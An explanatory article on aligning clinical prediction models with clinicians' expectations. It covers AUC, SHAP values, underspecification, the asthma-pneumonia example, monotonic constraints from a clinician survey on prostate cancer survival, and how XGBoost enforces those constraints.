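# Using clinicians' preferences about model behaviour to align clinical prediction models

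## Background: prediction models and what clinicians can say about them

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability of an outcome, such as survival at ten years, from facts about a patient, such as age, a blood test result or the stage of a tumour. These facts are called features or predictors. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for such models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate whether a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether an event will happen later. PREDICT, for example, is a prognostic model that estimates the chance that a woman with early breast cancer will survive five years. Doctors use such estimates when they decide whether to order more tests, refer a patient or start a treatment.

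A clinical prediction model can be right on average and still respond to a patient's features in ways that a doctor finds absurd. Researchers have therefore tried to collect clinicians' judgements about how a model should respond and use them to choose, constrain or retrain it. This is usually called alignment.

### Training, testing and the AUC

Developers start with the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to minimise a measure of error, called the loss function, on those records. A flexible model will also fit chance patterns in the records (overfitting), so testing it on the same patients makes it look more accurate than it is. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. Using data on 20,207 trauma patients, they repeatedly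 fitted a model of death within 28 days with four real predictors and ten that were random noise. With all the data, the model scored 0.815 on the AUC, a scale explained below. When it was fitted to small samples and tested on the same patients, it scored anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1.

The remedy is to test the model on patients whose records were not used in training. Developers can set some records aside, or they can use cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every group. External validation uses data from other hospitals or years.

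The most common score in these tests is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three patients survived, with predicted survival of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two died, with predictions of 0.7 and 0.4. The model ranks the survivor higher in five of the six possible pairs of a survivor and a patient who died, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

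The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can miss errors in the probabilities themselves. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in their data. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman's estimated risk would then be high enough to justify major surgery. A calibration check, which compares predicted with observed frequencies, would catch that fault.

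### Accuracy and behaviour

An invented patient, a 70-year-old man, has stage 2 prostate cancer (out of 4 stages) and a PSA level of 14. PSA, or prostate-specific antigen, is a protein in the blood that tends to rise with the disease. One model, model B, gives him a 59% chance of being alive in ten years. If the stage is changed to 3 and everything else stays the same, the model's prediction rises to 61%.

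No oncologist would accept that, but it may not lower the model's test score. The AUC compares predictions for real patients at their actual stages, so it leaves out the man with the edited stage. It measures accuracy, whereas the edit shows the model's behaviour, meaning how its output responds to its inputs. A second model, A, might have the same AUC but drop from 69% to 61% after the same edit. Researchers use the term underspecification when one training procedure can yield many equally accurate models that behave differently. The pattern is plausible. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees on the same prostate cancer records, and neither predicted the steady fall in survival with stage that clinicians expect.

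What the oncologist wants here has a mathematical name, monotonicity. A function is monotonic in one feature if its output never rises, or never falls, as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. For stage and survival the requirement is

$$f(x) \le f(x') \quad \text{whenever } x_{\text{stage}} \ge x'_{\text{stage}} \text{ and all other features are equal.}$$

The requirement allows flat stretches. It constrains the direction of the response but not its size, which is part of its appeal, because a clinician may be sure that survival does not improve as stage advances without knowing whether it drops by four points or nine.

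Analysts often draw a partial dependence plot to see whether a model meets the requirement. In the procedure Vallon and colleagues describe, the analyst lists every value of the feature that occurs in the data, in ascending order. The analyst then assigns the first value to every patient in the test set, whatever their real value, runs the model on all of them and averages the predictions. After repeating this for each remaining value, the analyst plots the averages against the values, with an interval of two standard errors around each average.

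The plot is easy to read, and Vallon and colleagues use it as their working test. They count a model as inconsistent with clinical expectation if the plot for a chosen feature slopes the wrong way. But the plot shows an average, which can hide wrong predictions for individual patients. If a later stage raises one patient's prediction from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowers another's from 0.70 to 0.60, the mean falls from 0.75 to 0.72. The plot slopes down as it should, even though the first patient's prediction moves the wrong way. So a model can have a monotonic plot without being monotonic, although every monotonic model has a monotonic plot.

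### SHAP values

SHAP values work at the level of the single patient. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed them as a way to divide one prediction among the features that produced it:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the base value, the model's average prediction before it has any information about the patient, and each $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, which can be positive or negative. The method reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. In most models this change depends on which features were already revealed, so the method averages it over every possible order.

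For a linear model with unrelated features, no averaging is necessary. Each feature's share is its weight times the patient's value minus the average, $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$. Suppose models A and B are both linear, and the average patient is 65 years old, at stage 2, with a PSA of 10. Model A subtracts 0.008 from predicted survival for each year of age, 0.08 for each stage and 0.005 for each unit of PSA. The invented man at stage 3 is five years older than average, so his age share is −0.008 × 5 = −0.04. The same calculation gives his other shares. Model B's weights for age, stage and PSA are −0.02, +0.02 and −0.015.

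| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Age 70 (average 65) | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Stage 3 (average 2) | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| PSA 14 (average 10) | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Predicted survival | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The two models return the same number for different reasons, and only the table gives B away. One can also measure how far apart they are. Add up the absolute differences line by line, 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.04, and the result is 0.20. This is the SHAP distance for the patient. (Vallon and colleagues include any difference in the base values, which here is zero.)

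Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of shares satisfies three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the shares add up to the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that this result holds once the analyst has fixed a rule for what the model is supposed to predict when some features are unknown. Different rules give different values, so the proof does not make SHAP values the one true account of a prediction, as is sometimes thought. Suppose that older patients tend to have higher PSA. If the rule fills in a missing PSA with values typical of 70-year-olds, some of the effect of PSA is credited to age. If it fills in values from all patients alike, age is credited only with its own effect. Anyone who shows SHAP values to a doctor has already chosen such a rule, even if they did not realise it.

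### Four things an expert may supply

Clinicians can give a model's developer four kinds of information, which much of the literature does not distinguish. They can label a patient's case, for example by saying that a scan shows a fracture. They can state a factual belief about a relationship, such as that survival falls as stage rises, other things being equal. They can make a value judgement about errors, such as how many times worse it is to miss a cancer than to operate unnecessarily. They can also state a preference between two models.

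Labels, beliefs about relationships and value judgements differ in what could show the expert wrong. A biopsy or a second reading can overturn a label, and enough data can overturn a belief about stage and survival, but no patient record can refute a value judgement. Van Calster and colleagues give an example with ADNEX. Surgeons often operate aggressively when the probability of malignancy reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. When clinicians from different countries discussed the threshold, acceptable answers ranged from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations) to 40% (one and a half). These clinicians may agree on every fact about ovarian tumours. Averaging their thresholds would settle a conflict rather than pool evidence, as averaging their beliefs about a relationship would, and someone has to be accountable for how the conflict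 is settled.

Papers use the word "preference" for different kinds of information from clinicians. *Logic-Logit*, a 2026 paper on modelling choices with logical rules, extracts "drug preference" rules from the treatments that doctors gave to sepsis patients in an American database of intensive care records. One rule links norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, to slow clotting and a diastolic pressure of 59 or less. Here the doctors supplied recorded treatments, which a learning algorithm handles as labels. In *Human-Guided Learning of Column Networks* (2019), a "preference" is an if-then rule that makes some label more or less likely, which is in effect a factual belief. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) uses "implicit user preferences" for how a doctor weighs false positives against false negatives, which is a value judgement.

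Clinicians can also make value judgements about outcomes rather than errors. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare two outcome profiles, for example weighing tremor against cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease, without being told which treatment led to which. The method records the probability that a clinician prefers one profile for a given type of patient, so disagreement between clinicians stays visible.

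*MedArena* (2026) comes closest to the fourth meaning. In it, 305 clinicians chose between answers from different language models, though each vote concerned one answer to one question. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) treats overrides, where a clinician rejects or modifies a system's recommendation, as implicit preferences. An override could express any of the four meanings, since the doctor may have noticed a wrong diagnosis or may weigh the risks differently.

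At least one paper, *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction* (2016), distinguishes methods that find out what users prefer from its own aim, which is to use what experts know to improve a prediction. The distinction is harder to draw when a clinician chooses between two models, because a developer cannot tell from the choice alone why she made it. She may prefer model A because model B is built on a wrong assumption about stage, because A errs on the side she thinks safer, or because A's chart looks tidier.

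### From feedback to a changed model

Whatever the expert supplies, someone has to turn it into a change in the model. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on incorporating expert feedback into model updates*, sorted the ways of doing this. (They too write of "preferences" throughout, for labels, constraints, error costs and choices among models.) Their taxonomy has two axes. Feedback may concern the domain, as a general statement about how the model should work, or single cases, which they call observations. A radiologist who names the region that matters in every X-ray gives domain feedback; one who draws a box around the fracture in each image gives observation feedback. The developer can then change the dataset, the loss function or the parameters. That makes six combinations, with examples drawn from their review:

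| | Change to the dataset | Change to the loss function | Change to the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback about the domain | Add rotated copies of images, so that orientation stops mattering | Penalise violations of a stated rule, such as a fairness condition | Edit a coefficient by hand, or choose among finished models |
| Feedback about single cases | Label, relabel or reweight selected cases | Make errors on some cases cost more | Add or drop a feature |

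Chen and colleagues illustrate the columns with a request for monotonicity. A public official wants a project's chance of funding to go up with the population it serves. Suppose the current model gives a town of 20,000 people a probability of 0.50 and an otherwise identical town of 30,000 a probability of 0.45.

A developer who works on the dataset adds or removes examples. He might add both towns with a common target of 0.475 and retrain the model. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) automates a similar process. Its method trains the model, searches for places where the model breaks monotonicity, adds the counterexamples it finds to the training data, and repeats these steps for a set number of rounds.

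If he works on the loss function, the examples stay as they are and the violation gets a price. Training now minimises

$$\text{error on the data} + \lambda \cdot \max\bigl(0,\ f(20{,}000) - f(30{,}000)\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much a violation matters. At present the second term is $\lambda \times 0.05$, and it vanishes once the larger town scores at least as high. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) uses the slope of the model at each training point in place of pairs of towns. The weakness of such penalties, according to *DIM* (2025), is that they act only on local slopes and often need careful tuning. With a small $\lambda$ violations survive, and with a large one the fit to the data suffers.

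The last option is to restrict the parameters so that a violation cannot arise. In a linear model, this means barring negative weights on population. In a neural network, the developer can square the weights to make them all non-negative. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) does this in a clinical model so that the probability of an event having happened by a given time never falls as time passes. However, squaring every weight makes the output rise with every input, so a developer who wants this only for population has to restrict only the paths from that input.

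Only the restriction on parameters gives a guarantee for towns that nobody checked. It also leaves the least room for the official to be mistaken, because no amount of contrary data can correct the model. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) includes an older survey of the techniques, which also lists relabelling, penalties and restricted functions, and adds a fourth strategy of repairing violations after training.

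Chen and colleagues also argue that an expert's feedback may change little if she cares only about performance on patients like those in the training data, because ordinary training already optimises for that. Feedback is worth collecting when she wants something besides accuracy, such as a model that behaves in a particular way.

### The loop borrowed from language models

The monotonicity fixes all assume that the expert can state the rule. Nobody can write down what makes a language model's answer good, so developers of language models turned to comparisons, which don't require a stated rule. Vallon and colleagues sketch how the same procedure might work for a clinical prediction model. First, the training pipeline generates several outputs for one patient, and a clinician ranks them from best to worst. Once clinicians have ranked outputs for many patients, the developers train a reward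 model, which is a second model that predicts which output clinicians would prefer. Finally, they optimise the original pipeline to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Doctors can usually rank a language model's answers easily. A doctor can read two answers about chest pain and see that one leaves out the heart. A prediction model, however, returns one number. For the man of 70, models A and B both return 61%, so there is nothing to rank. If they had returned 61% and 66%, the doctor would be little better off, because both figures are compatible with his being alive or dead in ten years. She objects to how model B uses the stage, which the number does not show.

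So the clinician needs to see some of how the model reached its prediction. Vallon and colleagues chose bar charts of SHAP values, with the five most important features for each model side by side. Model B's positive bar for stage 3 would stand out on such a chart, but other faults would not. Suppose a model gives cancer stage a SHAP value of −0.08 for a patient at stage 3 and −0.05 for the same patient at stage 4. The model predicts a better outcome as the cancer worsens, which is what the clinicians objected to, but a clinician who sees the chart for only one stage will just see a negative bar of plausible size.

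## Theory: why accuracy leaves a model's behaviour open

A good test score usually doesn't determine how a model responds to its inputs, so clinicians' views about how it should respond are not redundant. One training procedure can return many equally accurate models, which developers often treat as interchangeable although they may respond to patients quite differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that this underspecification is a key reason why models with good scores behave badly in use.

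### Two models with the same AUC

Models A and B, the two linear models from the SHAP table above, show how this can happen. The table gives their predictions for five invented men in a test set. The third is the 70-year-old from the earlier examples.

| Man | Age | Stage | PSA | After ten years | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 6 | alive | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 65 | 2 | 6 | alive | 0.77 | 0.81 |
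| 3 | 70 | 2 | 14 | alive | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 70 | 2 | 10 | dead | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 75 | 3 | 18 | dead | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Each model ranks the survivor higher in five of the six possible pairs, so both have an AUC of 0.83. Both get the same pair wrong, men 3 and 4. Model B does slightly better on another common score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, with survival counted as 1 and death as 0 (0.17 against 0.19 for model A, where lower is better). Yet B's predicted chance of survival rises with stage, while A's falls.

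This does little harm to B's accuracy because the older men in the group have both higher PSA levels and later-stage tumours. B gives age and PSA the weight that A gives stage, so the two models produce similar totals when all three rise together. Their predictions differ for patients who don't fit this pattern. For a 60-year-old man with a PSA of 6 and a stage 4 tumour, A predicts 65% and B predicts 95%. A hospital with few such patients could use B for years without noticing the problem.

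### Stress tests

Researchers look for such differences with stress tests, which examine a model's behaviour instead of its average score. Vallon and colleagues list three kinds, originally outlined by D'Amour's team. A subgroup analysis scores the model separately on parts of the data, for example on men with stage 4 tumours. A distribution shift evaluation scores it on a different mix of patients, such as another hospital's. A contrastive evaluation changes an input, such as a man's tumour stage, and checks whether the output responds as it should.

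D'Amour and colleagues stress-tested models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from hospital records. The models had similar test scores but behaved differently when the researchers shifted the times of the laboratory tests. The hour of a blood test probably reflects the ward's routine more than the patient's kidney function, so a model that relies on it could fail in a hospital that tests blood at different times.

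A stress test can show that two models differ, but someone still has to decide which is right. This is easy when they differ in how they handle the timing of blood tests, but it takes medical knowledge when the difference is in the effect of a tumour's stage or a drug.

### The argument for asking experts

Leo Breiman described the same situation in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), he used it to warn that two statisticians can fit different models to the same data, both fitting well, and still reach different conclusions about how nature works. More recent papers treat the effect as an opportunity. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that developers who know they have many good models can choose among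 them instead of accepting whatever the algorithm returns. *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity* (2024) names monotonicity as one property they might select for.

Applied to medicine, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many models are about equally accurate on a given clinical dataset.
2. These models differ in ways that matter when doctors use them.
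3. Clinicians know which behaviour is right.
4. So a developer who chooses among these models by clinicians' judgement loses no accuracy and gains reliability.

D'Amour and colleagues claim that a model can behave well without losing accuracy. Vallon and colleagues consider clinicians' accumulated experience crucial to a trustworthy model.

There is good evidence that equally accurate models are common. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients with pneumonia and tested them on 4,352 others. Each model picked out a given share of patients as survivors, and the researchers counted how many of those had died. For every share from 10% to 60%, the models' error rates were within 1% of one another, though the models used different sets of variables. Caruana, Lou and colleagues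 (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later compared five methods on the same patients and found AUCs between 0.843 and 0.857. One reason, according to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, is that noisy processes tend to produce data that many models fit about equally well, though researchers have proved this only for specific cases. Outcomes such as death from pneumonia, or survival ten years after cancer treatment, are noisy because they depend on a great deal that no record contains.

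But on some datasets, models do differ in accuracy. Caruana and colleagues report that on another pneumonia dataset from the same period, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. Even a large set of accurate models may not include one that behaves as clinicians want.

Whether the differences matter depends on where they fall. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that equally accurate models disagree most near decision boundaries, where a small difference in the prediction can change what happens to a person, and that the disagreement falls disproportionately on minority groups. Other differences affect nobody until the model is used on different data. In Caruana's pneumonia data, no patient has a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, because the database stored normal rates as zero. Two models could have opposite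 curves across that range and still give every patient in the database the same prediction. If a hospital that records actual heart rates adopted one of them, most of its patients would fall in that range, where the model had no data to learn from.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The hardest premise to defend is that clinicians know which behaviour is right. The usual example supporting it is more complicated than it looks. In the 1990s an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients.

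Doctors knew it would be wrong and dangerous to base admissions on this pattern, but the pattern was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than the other patients. None of the 46 variables Cooper and colleagues list for each patient records treatment, so this explanation relies on knowledge from outside the data. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Caruana co-wrote, presents it only as something researchers suspect.

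Some invented figures show where the danger lies. Suppose that 8% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 11% of other patients die with ordinary hospital care, but that 25% of asthmatic patients would die if they stayed at home:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) = 0.08, \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home}) = 0.25.$$

A model trained on hospital records correctly estimates patients' risk of death with hospital care, but the decision about admission requires their risk if sent home. A doctor who sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10% will send home the asthmatic patients and admit the rest. Cooper and colleagues hoped to identify people whom doctors could treat at home, but their data included only hospitalised patients. They wrote that such predictions would need careful validation, preferably in randomised trials.

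D'Amour and colleagues class this case as a structural conflict rather than underspecification. In a structural conflict, the behaviour that scores best on the test data is not the behaviour that users need. In the example, only 8% of the asthmatic patients in the test set died, so a model that gave them a risk of 25% would score worse, and the developer cannot find a better-behaved model among the equally accurate ones. Following the doctors is still the right choice despite the lower accuracy, because the test set measures accuracy on patients who received the care that patients might lose if the model were used.

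The doctors' knowledge also had limits. They could tell that the model had the direction of asthma's effect wrong, but not what the risk at home would have been, and no one could estimate that from the records because every patient in them was in hospital. They also could not know what else was wrong with the model, and expert judgement makes a model more reliable only in the respects that someone has thought to check. The project's researchers had ways to remove the asthma pattern from their neural networks, but they used logistic regression instead because no one could inspect the networks for similar errors. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to the old data in 2015, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest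 pain. The original project had not noticed the last two patterns.

### What "all else fixed" means

Clinicians expect survival to fall as cancer stage rises, with everything else fixed. This may be a causal belief about what would happen to a man if his tumour were more advanced and he were otherwise the same, rather than a statement about a model's inputs and output. A predictive model compares different men whose other recorded features match but who may differ in ways that were not recorded.

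Suppose that a model knows each man's age, PSA, stage and treatment, but not how fit he is. Among men of 70 who had their prostates removed, ten-year survival is as follows:

| | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit men | 80% | 72% |
| Frail men | 50% | 42% |
| Who has the operation | half fit, half frail | only fit men |
| Survival among all men operated on | 65% | 72% |

A later stage lowers every man's chance of survival by eight percentage points, as the clinicians expect. But surgeons turn away frail men with stage 3 tumours, so the men they operate on at that stage live longer on average than those at stage 2. A model that predicts 65% survival at stage 2 and 72% at stage 3 is exactly right about the men who had surgery, but it violates monotonicity.

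Forcing the model to be monotonic would not solve the problem. The constraint would move both figures to a single value between 65% and 72%, making at least one of them wrong. It also would not help a surgeon who is considering an operation on a frail man with a stage 3 tumour, whose real chance is 42%. A measure of fitness would help, because the model's predictions would then fall with stage in both groups without a constraint.

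Adding the missing variable is not always enough. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020), which also discusses the asthma case, warns that some features lie on the path between a cause and the outcome, or change the effect of other features, and that a model must handle these differently. Intensive care is such a feature. It comes after the doctor has recognised the asthma and before the patient recovers or dies, so a doctor still deciding whether to admit the patient has no value to enter yet.

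The prostate cancer models that Vallon and colleagues trained include treatment among their features, so this kind of selection could have affected them. The researchers say that the exact causes of an unexpected curve are hard to identify, and mention selection bias, noise and underspecification. Their summary figures make a shortage of data plausible too. Stage has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so roughly nine in ten of the men were at stage 2, and the rest of the curve depends on comparatively few patients.

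### Noise, treatment or a discovery

When a model's response surprises clinicians, it may reflect chance, how hospitals treated the patients, or a fact about the disease that they have not yet learned. Clinicians should react differently to each explanation, and could tell the explanations apart with different data.

| Origin of the pattern | Refit on new patients from the same hospitals | Refit where hospitals treat such patients differently | What clinicians should do |
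|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | It disappears | It disappears | Correct it |
| Treatment | It remains | It changes or disappears | Correct it if the model will influence that treatment |
| Unknown fact | It remains | It remains | Leave it in and investigate |

In Caruana's pneumonia model, predicted risk drops after the age of 100. The database contains very few patients that old, and when the researchers refitted the model 100 times on resampled data, the results for the oldest patients varied widely. They concluded that the drop was probably not real, though they noted in a footnote that people who reach 100 may be unusually robust. A clinician who flattens the age curve there therefore contradicts almost no evidence.

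Risk also jumps slightly at 67, where the estimates vary much less. Caruana and colleagues think this jump may be real. Many people at the time retired at about 65, and retirement may have changed how active they were, what insurance they had and how soon they saw a doctor. If so, the jump should come at a different age in countries where people retire later. A clinician who smoothed the jump away because bodies do not change suddenly at 67 would be removing information.

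A third irregularity, a rise at about age 86, is harder to classify. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the model may have fitted noise. Caruana and colleagues suggest training on another sample to see whether the rise persists. That would test whether it was due to chance, but if it persisted, more patients from the same hospitals could not show whether age or treatment was responsible. Wang and colleagues say that finding the true effect of age would require causal experiments. Such experiments are often impossible because withholding care at random is usually unethical. Researchers may instead have to compare hospitals with different practices, but those hospitals will also differ in other ways.

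The same uncertainty arises in a model that Wang and colleagues describe, which predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The risk curve for body temperature has a peak at about 96°F, where the risk is higher than at 95°F, and they could find no physiological reason for this. The curve also dips between 103°F and 104°F. They suspected that treatment caused the dip, because doctors may first give a drug to lower the fever and wait to see how the child responds. Both interpretations are reasonable, but they come from people looking at a graph, and nobody has run the test that would confirm either one.

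When clinicians misjudge the cause of a pattern, a weak expectation does less damage than a strong one. Requiring only that the risk of death never falls with age removes the drop in predicted risk after 100 but keeps the jumps at 67 and 86. Also requiring a smooth curve removes the jumps as well.

### When data should outweigh the expert

The best case for trusting the data starts with the limits of clinicians' experience. Clinicians also learn from patients, but they see far fewer than the 85,432 men in Vallon's dataset, and they see them after treatment, so their experience can mislead them in the same ways as the records. Vallon and colleagues concede that a clinician-led approach may miss patterns that only large datasets can reveal. Clinicians cannot learn anything from a model that has to agree with them, and nobody would have seen the jump at 67 if a developer had smoothed the curve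 in advance. If clinicians are right about a relationship, enough data should confirm it without their help.

The original pneumonia project offers a little direct evidence that an algorithm can find the shape of risk curves better than experts can. Medical experts had divided age and other continuous measurements into ranges they considered clinically meaningful, such as ten age bands from 18–39 to 89 and over. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on these ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The loss is small, and it concerns where to draw lines, which is a more detailed judgement than whether risk goes up or down.

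More data will not always reveal what is true, because it reduces only the error due to chance. Ten times as many hospital records would have given the pneumonia researchers a more precise estimate of how asthmatic patients fare in intensive care, but not of how they would fare without it. Testing the model at another hospital would not have helped if that hospital also sent its asthmatic patients to intensive care. So the data deserve more weight than the expert when there are many patients of the relevant kind and future patients will receive the same care as past ones. When such patients are rare, or when the model will change their care, the expert may know something that the records cannot show.

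Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, tested a disagreement of this kind. Their model predicts whether a child in intensive care will be successfully off a ventilator twelve hours later. One of its rules picked out children who had been on the ventilator for only twelve hours and were slightly less sedated than average. None of these children succeeded in the training data, but clinicians rated their chances as better than average. The success rate for this group was 20% in later patients from the same unit and 40% in a second hospital, both closer to the clinicians' view. When the researchers reduced the influence of rules that clinicians disputed, the best of the resulting models had an AUC of 0.799 in the second hospital, compared with 0.791 for the original. In the first hospital its AUC was 0.814, compared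 with 0.817 for the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gain is slight and comes from the best of several versions. The zero in the training data may also reflect the study's design more than the children. The study excluded any child who spent less than 24 hours on a ventilator, so a child at hour 12 had almost no chance of being recorded as off it 12 hours later. The clinicians were instead estimating how such children usually do.

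## Surveys of expected relationships, built into models as constraints

The clinicians in Digitale's study judged rules that a model had already learned. Before training a model, developers can also ask clinicians what they expect and build the answers into it. For prostate cancer, Vallon and colleagues surveyed clinicians about how each feature should affect survival, turned the answers into monotonic constraints, and compared the resulting model with an unconstrained one.

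### The survey

The team's engineers worked with specialists at the Stanford Cancer Center and the Palo Alto Veterans Affairs Hospital, and five clinicians completed the survey. For each feature, the clinicians stated how an increase would affect a prostate cancer patient's chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. The researchers shortlisted the features for which a majority thought an increase would always raise survival or always lower it. They then discussed the shortlist with their main clinical collaborator, Mark Buyyounouski, one of the paper's two senior authors.

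Nine features came out of this process, and the clinicians expected all nine to lower survival. They are:

- age at diagnosis
- a comorbidity score, which reflects the patient's other illnesses
- the highest PSA level before treatment
- the T, N and M stages, which describe the original tumour, spread to the lymph nodes and spread to distant organs
- the overall stage group, which combines them
- the primary and secondary Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the two most common kinds of cancer cell in the tumour look

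The researchers had considered taking such relationships from published studies instead. They decided this would take too long and would only work if someone had written down what clinicians learn from experience.

### The patients

The data came from the National Cancer Database, a registry that now covers about 72% of new cancer cases in the United States. The models used 23 features, including treatment, insurance and the income of the patient's neighbourhood, to predict whether a man would be alive ten years after surgery or radiotherapy. Because this required ten years of follow-up, the researchers used only men diagnosed in 2004 and 2005. After all exclusions, 85,432 men remained, and 74.9% of them had survived ten years.

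One of these exclusions could distort the relationships the study is about. The researchers dropped men who were alive at their last contact if that contact came less than ten years after treatment, because nobody knew whether they had survived ten years. They kept every man known to have died within ten years. Suppose that 80 of 100 men with stage 2 tumours survive ten years, and 70 of 100 with stage 3 tumours. Hospitals lose touch with half of the stage 2 survivors, who feel well and stop coming, but with only a tenth of the stage 3 survivors. The data then contain 40 survivors and 20 deaths at stage 2 (67% survival) and 63 survivors and 30 deaths at stage 3 (68%), so survival appears to rise with stage.

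Nobody has shown that this happened in the registry. Vallon and colleagues acknowledge possible selection bias but don't expect it to affect their main results much, because they wanted to study how models misbehave rather than build one for hospitals. But selection can cause the misbehaviour, so it matters for their study too.

The exclusions also left a healthier and more uniform group. Average PSA fell from 13.1 to 9.9, and the standard deviation of the stage group fell from 0.7 to 0.3, which helps explain why so few of the men were at stages other than 2.

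### How boosted trees enforce a constraint

Vallon and colleagues used XGBoost, a software library that builds gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, called splits, such as whether a man's tumour is at stage 2 or below. Each final group, or leaf, has one number. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up their numbers for each patient. To grow a tree, the algorithm tries many possible splits and keeps the one with the largest gain, or reduction in error.

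According to XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a page of the library's documentation, a developer imposes constraints by giving each feature a number: 1 if the prediction may never fall as the feature rises, −1 if it may never rise, and 0 for no constraint. The nine features from the survey each get −1. The code in XGBoost's *split_evaluator.h*, from the library's plug-in for graphics processors and similar hardware, shows how the algorithm then enforces these settings:

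1. If a split on a constrained feature would put the two sides in the wrong order, the algorithm sets its gain to minus infinity, so it never chooses that split.
2. When it accepts a split on a constrained feature, it takes the midpoint between the two sides' numbers. For a −1 feature, the midpoint becomes a floor for the side with lower values and a ceiling for the side with higher values.
3. All later splits on either side inherit these limits. If a new group's number falls outside them, the algorithm moves it to the limit.

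This example applies the rules to 100 invented men. To keep the arithmetic simple, each group's number is the share of its men who survived, though in a real boosted model it is a correction to the earlier trees. Stage and PSA both have a constraint of −1.

| Proposed split | Lower values | Higher values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 men, by stage 1–2 or 3–4 | 48 of 60 alive (0.80) | 24 of 40 alive (0.60) | Accepted, with a midpoint of 0.70 |
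| The 40 men at stage 3–4, by stage 3 or 4 | 17 of 30 alive (0.57) | 7 of 10 alive (0.70) | Refused |
| The same 40 men, by PSA up to 10 or above 10 | 15 of 20 alive (0.75) | 9 of 20 alive (0.45) | Accepted, but 0.75 becomes 0.70 |

The algorithm rejects the second split because predicted survival would be higher at stage 4 than at stage 3. An unconstrained tree could have made this split, since it fits the data for these men slightly better than a single prediction does.

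The third split has the right direction for PSA, but its prediction of 0.75 is above the 0.70 ceiling that the first split set for men at stage 3–4. A later split could give some men at stage 1–2 a prediction of 0.72, and without the ceiling, changing one of those men's stage to 3 might then raise his prediction to 0.75. The midpoint rule prevents this by keeping predictions at 0.70 or higher for stage 1–2 and at 0.70 or lower for stage 3–4. The ceiling reduces the split's gain, measured as the fall in total squared error, from 0.90 to 0.85, and the algorithm uses the lower figure when comparing this split with others.

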